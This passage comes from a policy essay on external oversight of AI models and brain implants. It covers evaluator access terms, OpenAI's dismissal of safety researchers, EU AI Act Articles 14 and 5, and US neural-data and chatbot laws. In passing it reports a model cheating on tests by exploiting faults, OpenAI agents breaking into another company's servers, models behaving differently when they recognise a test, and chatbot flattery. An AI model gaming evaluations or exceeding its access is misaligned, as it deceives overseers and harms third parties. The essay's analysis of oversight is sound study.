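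|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The model and its written reasoning, through an online interface | Six people with laptops, office space and internal tools; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Publication | OpenAI had to approve the report | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

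The June report was unflattering even though OpenAI approved it. METR (2026) wrote that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested on the same setup, where cheating means exploiting faults in the test or breaking the rules of a task. But readers could not know whether OpenAI had asked for changes. Under the October terms, METR can at least say that something was removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

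Anthropic and OpenAI select their own reviewers, a concern that experts raised in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but those examiners are more independent because a bank doesn't choose them and can't send them home. METR is the only evaluator with employee-level access. SecureBio, which examines biological risks, has Anthropic's lowest tier of access and needs the company's approval to publish.

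OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive pledged in September. He thinks one of the four, Goodfire, seems closer to a contractor. Its work may well make the models safer, but it isn't an audit, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make improvements.

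### The dismissals at OpenAI

An examiner inside a company depends on staff who are willing to talk for much of its information. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face.

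OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, reports that the company suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to an outside researcher. Its security staff examined their phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with him on Signal. OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but said this was not the only reason for the firings. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it remained committed to outside evaluators.

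The researchers reject this account and deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups. Wang said the company cited her repeated access to an executive's email. By her account, she had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year before, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

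The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not described a specific breach. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz is sceptical of the company but accepts that it may have legal and practical reasons for saying little. The researchers also have an interest in having their version believed.

The position of the outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, shows how such a dispute can arise even if everyone acts in good faith. He worked for another safety organisation, Redwood Research, when METR contracted him to help analyse the logs of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's staff therefore had a legitimate reason to talk to him, but the company's investigators later suspected him of leaking. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters, and METR has since hired him.

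Whatever OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties. His account is second-hand and comes from one side, but caution would be reasonable when nobody has fully explained the dismissals. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules would protect secrets as well as employees. The company could also let its board or an outside lawyer review the evidence before it dismisses anyone who serves as an evaluator's contact.

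Publication terms also affect an examiner's independence. Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, but an employee's warning could still stay out of the report. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

### Where each chain is thinnest

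The five questions give very different answers for an adaptive stimulator in the United States and for Claude.

| | Adaptive stimulator, examined by the FDA | Claude, examined by METR |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | By law; the manufacturer has no choice | By Anthropic |
| Funding | Taxes and fees, which the manufacturer owes whatever the decision | Donations, plus free use of companies' models |
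| Access | Trial data and factory; little of patients' daily lives | Internal tools and staff; no customer data or architecture |
| Publication | The manufacturer has no veto; trade secrets stay confidential | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| Power to stop use | Yes | No |

The FDA, the stimulator's outside examiner, is strong in every respect except access, which is poorest after approval. It can order a recall, but it needs a reason. When a patient's judgement changes slowly, that reason has to come from the patient, a relative or a clinician who sees the patient a few times a year. This is where oversight of the implant is weakest. A registry with yearly questionnaires would help, while more power for the FDA would make little difference.

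Claude's outside auditors have no power to stop a release, and even a damning report does not oblige Anthropic to act. Another weakness is that auditors mostly study other dangers. METR looks for signs that developers could lose control of their models, SecureBio reviews the risk of chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI's first assessments concern models during training and internal use. None of this work focuses on whether a chatbot makes its users too sure of themselves. University researchers have done much of the research on that question, usually with no more access than an ordinary customer. Sharma and colleagues, however, could study real conversations at scale, partly because two of them worked at Anthropic.

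### What outside access costs

Every outsider with access is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Letting examiners work on the company's own computers, as Anthropic does, means less material leaves the company.

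Trade secrets are harder to deal with because an examiner may need to know them. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR, saying such details are likely to leak. Yet the dismissed OpenAI researchers had warned that new architectures could make models harder to understand or control. An evaluator who can't see the architecture can still test how well monitors work on the finished model, but may learn too late that a design has made monitoring harder. As a compromise, a company could show the design to two or three named people who agree to publish only their conclusion about monitoring.

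Delay also harms patients and users. The gap between the Chinese and American averages is about four months, which is a long wait for someone who can't use their hands. A developer may replace an AI model before a four-month assessment of it is finished. Examiners can limit the delay by starting during development and checking only what has changed, though this means working more closely with the people they are examining.

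Privacy poses the most awkward choice in outside examinations of chatbots. Anthropic has good reason to keep customers' conversations from METR, since users never agreed to let an outside organisation read them. But flattery does its harm in real conversations, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Users can resolve this themselves by donating their records, as some did for Cheng and colleagues. Donors are not typical users, and a company could not confirm what they leave out, but it also could not choose the examiner, limit the questions or edit the results.

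## What the law requires and where it stops

Examiners with legal powers can enforce only what the law requires. Two articles of the European Union's AI Act come closest to addressing systems that alter their overseers. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and Article 5 bans certain kinds of manipulation. American states have passed narrower laws on brain data and chatbots, and several international bodies have issued advice.

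### What applies now

Article 5 already applies, but Article 14 does not. The EU postponed Article 14 through an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new dates below come from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and the date for Article 5 comes from *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator.

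| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5, manipulation and exploitation | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Article 14, stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14, AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment also added bans that took effect on 2 December 2026, but these concern AI-made sexual images of children and intimate images of people who have not consented.

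Medical devices may never come under Article 14. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of device law that would exempt them from the AI Act's high-risk requirements, though the Commission could add specific requirements later, as Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's public health committee supported removing duplicate requirements and asked for rules tailored to AI devices, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee also wanted health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. The final law still depends on negotiations with national governments.

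The industry body MedTech Europe objects to parallel requirements under two laws, and the law firm Hogan Lovells argues that the Commission's proposal would not amount to deregulation. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that a similar change would keep the "high-risk" label on devices but remove the duties attached to it. The critics have the better case on oversight. Device law already requires evidence of safety, but Article 14 contains the AI Act's only detailed list of what an overseer must be able to do, and nobody has yet written a replacement.

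Even if Article 14 still covers devices, many implants could fall outside it. Recital 12 of the Act, part of its explanatory preamble, excludes systems that only follow rules defined by people. An adaptive stimulator that compares beta power with two thresholds chosen by a clinician may therefore not count as AI. Device models already on sale when the rules begin to apply are also exempt until their design changes significantly.

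### Article 14, clause by clause

The first of the five paragraphs in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them for as long as the systems are in use.

The second sets the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It covers intended use and foreseeable misuse, and especially risks that remain after the developer has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists those requirements, which range from risk management and record keeping to cybersecurity. An implant that makes a patient manic clearly poses a risk to health, but it is harder to say whether a chatbot that makes its user slightly too sure of herself does. Most general chatbots are not high-risk systems anyway.

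The third paragraph requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider, usually the manufacturer, can build safeguards into the system, such as a fixed limit on an implant's current. It can also, or instead, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a hospital's on-call rota. The deployer is the organisation or professional that uses the system under its own authority.

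The fourth paragraph lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The fifth paragraph applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately confirm it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. The Act therefore requires more than one person's judgement in some cases, but it has no similar rule for a device that can change a person's judgement.

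### An implant at three in the morning

Suppose it is late 2028 and Article 14 applies to medical devices. A woman has gone home with an implant for depression. Its software learned from many patients' recordings how to adjust the current. At three in the morning, the current is too high. She is awake, elated and ordering furniture she can't afford. Her husband is asleep, her clinic is closed, and the hospital's on-call doctor has never met her.

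The law probably does not make the woman the overseer, even though she is the only person watching. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that people who use a system for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers. The manufacturer still has its own duties.

The hospital is a better candidate for deployer. Hospitals that use high-risk AI devices will probably count as deployers, according to the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices*. The Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But it is unclear whether a hospital still "uses" an implant under its authority once the patient is at home. If it does not, there may be no deployer to assign an overseer.

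The table compares the patient with the on-call doctor on the five abilities in the fourth paragraph.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Patient | On-call doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system and detect faults | Feels well, so has no reason to look | Knows nothing unless the implant sends an alert |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Trusts it, and her judgement has changed | Training may help |
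| Interpret its output | Can't feel the current | Needs the recordings and settings |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Could pause the implant but doesn't want to | Needs a remote link, or someone at the house |
| Stop it in a safe state | Could press the same button, but won't | Could telephone the husband and ask him to press it |

The patient can press the button, but the doctor is better able to judge when it should be pressed. The husband could press it on the doctor's advice, but he has no assigned role and may not know how the handset works.

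Article 14 can be read in two ways here. On the lenient reading, oversight need only be proportionate, so strict limits on the current and a review the next day are enough. On the stricter reading, somebody competent must be reachable all night because the implant is in use all night. The lenient reading seems reasonable for an implant that affects only movement. If an implant can change mood, the hospital should name an on-call clinician and a trusted person in advance, and the implant should alert both when the current stays unusually high. Article 14 permits this arrangement but does not clearly require it.

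The case also shows that the five abilities do not cover an overseer's loss of self-control. Four of them concern knowledge of the system and power over it, which correspond to epistemic access and causal power in Sterz and colleagues' account of effective oversight. Only awareness of over-reliance concerns the overseer's state of mind, and it addresses only misplaced trust in a machine's output. An overseer whose mood the machine has changed has lost some self-control, and a reminder about over-reliance will not restore it.

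### What Article 5 bans

Article 5(1)(a) deals with manipulation directly, and four conditions must all hold:

1. Somebody sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques are meant to distort a person's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made.
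4. The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The second condition is broader than it looks. The European Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, describe subliminal techniques as ones that influence people without their awareness. One example is a game with a brain-sensing headset that secretly trains players' brains to reveal bank details. The guidelines also cover unintended manipulation, such as when a system learns manipulative techniques because they earn better human feedback. Training on approval can produce flattery in the same way. The ban also extends to influence that people notice but can't resist, which matters because warning labels did not reliably protect users from a flattering chatbot.

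The third condition requires comparing the person's decision with the one they would otherwise have made, which can rarely be observed. The guidelines make this condition easier to prove by allowing evidence that a technique is capable of distorting decisions. Authorities normally consider the technique's effect on an average member of the group concerned, but they can consider its effect on a particular individual when the manipulation is personalised.

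Most of the influence described in earlier sections would not meet the fourth condition, significant harm. A novelist who overrates her chapters, for example, has not been significantly harmed. A heart attack is significant harm, and the guidelines treat a wellbeing chatbot that encourages a user to exercise to that point as prohibited, even if its provider never intended it. People who end a relationship after months of one-sided validation fall between these two cases. Authorities would have to weigh how severe, lasting and reversible the harm was, how many people it affected and how vulnerable they were.

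Covert influence that benefits people is outside the ban. In one of the guidelines' examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, and the ban does not apply because the health benefit outweighs the temporary discomfort. Medical treatment also has its own exemption, which allows subliminal techniques in treating a mental disease if the treatment follows the law and medical standards, including explicit consent from the patient or a legal representative. An approved implant used with consent would therefore rarely count as manipulation, even if it made a patient reckless. The exemption depends heavily on consent, but the guidelines do not address whether to seek consent again after the treatment has changed the patient.

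A second ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the first ban, it requires material distortion and significant harm, but it does not require proof that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. Disability includes long-term physical and mental impairments, so many people with Parkinson's disease or severe depression would qualify. Loneliness alone does not qualify, although a system that exploited it could still fall under the first ban.

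Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the national authority, so a relative can act for someone who has not noticed the influence. But the guidelines call for a narrow reading of the bans because the fines are so large. Article 5 therefore best suits flagrant cases and is unlikely to cover small changes in many people's judgement.

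### Advice on governing the whole infrastructure

In its statement *Governing neuro-AI* (Ethics Advice Mechanism, 8 September 2026), the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, argues that rules on personal data can't by themselves deal with the combination of AI and neurotechnology. It wants governments to treat this combination as an infrastructure made up of the devices, data pipelines, models, cloud services, business practices and institutions that together record and influence people's mental processes.

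Suppose a company trains a model on recordings from 10,000 implants and sends the resulting control rule to all of them. Data protection law covers whether each patient agreed to this use of the recordings. Even if every patient did, one company can now change the stimulation that 10,000 brains receive, and hospitals may have no other supplier. The group is concerned with that kind of power, which it attributes to political and economic choices as well as technical ones. It also stresses that these systems may infer mental states, adapt to a person and shape thinking through continuous feedback.

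ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) lists the group's five recommendations:

- stronger protection for neurodata and for inferences drawn from it
- responsible development of "brain foundation models", large AI models trained on brain data
- protection against disproportionate control when others use such data in decisions with serious consequences
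- public bodies with the capacity to govern these infrastructures
- a review of whether existing EU law is adequate

The infrastructure approach suits some failures that data law would miss, such as when headache patients lost access to the software that recalibrated their stimulators. Although it identifies a large problem, it leaves most of the rules for later. Two of the five recommendations are mainly about data, and none assigns anyone to watch a particular patient. The group acknowledges that many of the capabilities it discusses are unevenly developed, and asks for governance proportionate to present and plausible future capabilities.

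The statement is advisory. The recommendation on neurotechnology that UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2025 carries more political weight but lacks the force of a treaty. The first draft of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of neurotechnology* (2025) "recommends" that states take appropriate steps, including legislation where necessary. UNESCO's constitution requires members to put a recommendation before their national authorities within a year, but does not require them to follow it.

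The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its own recommendation in 2019. The European Brain Council's *European Charter for the Responsible Development of Neurotechnologies* calls it the first international standard in the field, but it is not legally binding either. The OECD's October 2026 paper on neurodata has even less standing because it creates no commitments for member governments. A patient could not sue a manufacturer for ignoring any of these texts, though a national parliament could turn parts of them into law.

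### American laws on brain data and companion chatbots

Several American states have passed binding laws on neural data, mostly by adding it to existing privacy statutes.

| State | In force | Main effect | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Companies need consent to process it | Covers data used, or meant to be used, to identify someone |
| California | January 2025 | Consumers can limit how companies use it | Excludes information inferred from non-neural data |
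| Montana | October 2025 | Companies need consent to collect and share it | Extends a law written for genetic data |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Companies need consent to process it | Covers the central nervous system only |

These laws could stop a headset company from selling recordings without permission, but they do not regulate what a device does to the brain. An implant that made its wearer impulsive could comply with all four if it recorded only what it needed and kept the data private. California's law also excludes inferred information, so it does not cover the profile a chatbot builds from conversation, even if that profile reveals more about a person than a brain recording would. The federal requirement in section 524B makes manufacturers secure connected devices, but it does not address the effects of a device that works as intended.

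California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, deals with companion chatbots, which are systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must:

- tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to crisis services
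- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours by default, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors
- report each year, from July 2027, on crisis referrals and their protocols for suicidal thoughts

The law has more force than many disclosure rules because people injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

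Of the law's requirements, the suicide protocol comes closest to regulating an effect on the user. It addresses a grave and recognisable danger, and its annual reports could show whether operators are responding to it. Most of the other duties concern disclosure, which may correct a user's belief about what the chatbot is without changing how its flattery affects them. A companion chatbot could tell an adult every day that all his friends were jealous of him and still satisfy the law if it also announced that it was an AI.

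### Whether the mind needs a right of its own

Some lawyers and campaigners think such gaps call for new rights, often called neurorights. The lawyer Colarocco, in *Europe’s AI Rulebook Leaves the Mind Exposed*, argues that EU law protects the mind only indirectly, through rules on data, products and unfair practices. He objects that Article 5 applies only to AI, so it does not cover an endless feed that a company tunes by ordinary A/B testing, however compulsive the feed becomes. He wants the law to prohibit subverting autonomous decisions by any means, and to recognise "cognitive sovereignty", ultimate control over one's own mental processes, as a fundamental right. The European Institute of Bioethics' *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) Recommendations to the European Commission* similarly asks the EU to include neurorights and "identity integrity" among fundamental rights.

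Miguel Ángel Elizalde, a legal scholar, argues in UOC's *Neurotechnologies and their growing links to AI pose a challenge* (2026) that existing rights to freedom of thought, privacy and integrity could be enough, without new ones, if courts interpret them with neurotechnology in mind. He says relying on existing rights avoids fragmenting the human rights system. He still warns that neurotechnology combined with AI could affect people's mental processes and behaviour.

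Other sceptics add that neural data currently reveals little. The inner-speech experiments partly support them, since Kunz and colleagues could not decode free thought into intelligible sentences even from electrodes inside the brain. But this addresses only the worry about privacy. A stimulator can change a person's mood without reading their thoughts, and a chatbot can do so without any brain data.

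The sceptics have a strong argument that existing law already covers some of these harms. Article 3 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to respect for their "physical and mental integrity". EU consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive business practices whether or not AI is involved and, according to the European Commission's guidelines, does not require significant harm. Colarocco's endless feed might therefore already be unlawful if it distorted what people bought. He could reply that the Charter mainly binds public authorities, and that consumer law deals with commercial decisions and does little for someone whose values have changed.

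A new right would still need a test for when influence becomes a violation, because antidepressants, teachers and brain implants all change minds, often in ways people are grateful for. Colarocco's phrase, "the subversion of autonomous decision-making", is close to the AI Act's "appreciably impairing" an informed decision, so courts would face much the same problem of proof with either. Extending the present ban to systems that don't count as AI would close a gap that includes implants with simple threshold rules. For subtler effects, requiring manufacturers to measure changes in judgement would probably help patients sooner than a new right, because neither a patient nor a court can establish a violation without measurements.

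Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity. Colarocco cites this as proof that such a programme is feasible, but concedes that its implementation has been uneven.

### Could a regulator apply Richter's rule?

Richter proposes a principle for deciding what an implant may do alone. He distinguishes three levels of autonomy, adapted from the philosopher Christoph Hubig:

- **Operational autonomy** is the freedom to choose the means to a given goal, as a driver-assistance system does.
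- **Strategic autonomy** is the freedom to choose or rank goals within a general framework, as a self-driving car does when it takes a detour to save time.
- **Moral autonomy** is the ability to recognise a principle as one's own reason for acting. Richter thinks no machine has it.

Richter argues that delegating operational or strategic decisions to a brain-computer interface is acceptable if it preserves or increases the patient's autonomy. Software that helps a paralysed person select letters easily meets this condition, because the person still decides what to say and delegates only the means of saying it. An epilepsy implant that acts on a seizure may also meet it, since it gives patients more control over their lives, but Richter wants them to be able to deactivate it.

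Richter's harder case is a woman with an implant for depression who attends a funeral. The implant detects brain activity that resembles depression and treats it, although grief is appropriate there. This amounts to a strategic decision about how she should feel, made without information about where she is. Richter would like the device to ask her first, but admits that this is often impractical.

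A regulator could apply the first part of the principle now by requiring each manufacturer to list the decisions its device makes and to identify which ones choose means and which choose or rank goals. Raising the current to keep beta power within a range set by the clinician is a choice of means. Deciding that a patient's mood matters more than her sleep tonight is a choice between goals, and would need stronger safeguards. People will sometimes dispute the classification, but manufacturers could document it in an ordinary application for approval.

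The second part is much harder, because the regulator would have to establish that the patient's autonomy was preserved. Richter holds that a brainwashed person still acts autonomously at the operational and strategic levels. A patient whose values an implant had changed could therefore plan, choose and pursue goals as competently as before. Any loss would be at the moral level, and he maintains that nobody can read a person's moral reasons from words or actions. He accepts that his framework needs further specification and empirical study, and suggests asking patients structured questions, such as whether they feel in control of movements that a device assists. Their answers can help, but in the worst case the device has influenced those too.

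Before approving a device that makes strategic decisions, a regulator could require safeguards that make a person's loss of autonomy easier to detect and reverse. These could include a readable record of those decisions, a pause control, assessments by a relative and, where safe, scheduled reviews with the device switched off.

Richter's wording would also need tightening. He allows patients to hand strategic decisions to a device as long as they can "comprehend, assess, challenge, or interrupt" its functioning. If any one of the four is enough, an off switch would satisfy the rule, even for a patient who has become too content to use it. A regulator would do better to require all four abilities and test them while the device is running. If a patient fails the test, someone else would need the authority to call for a review.
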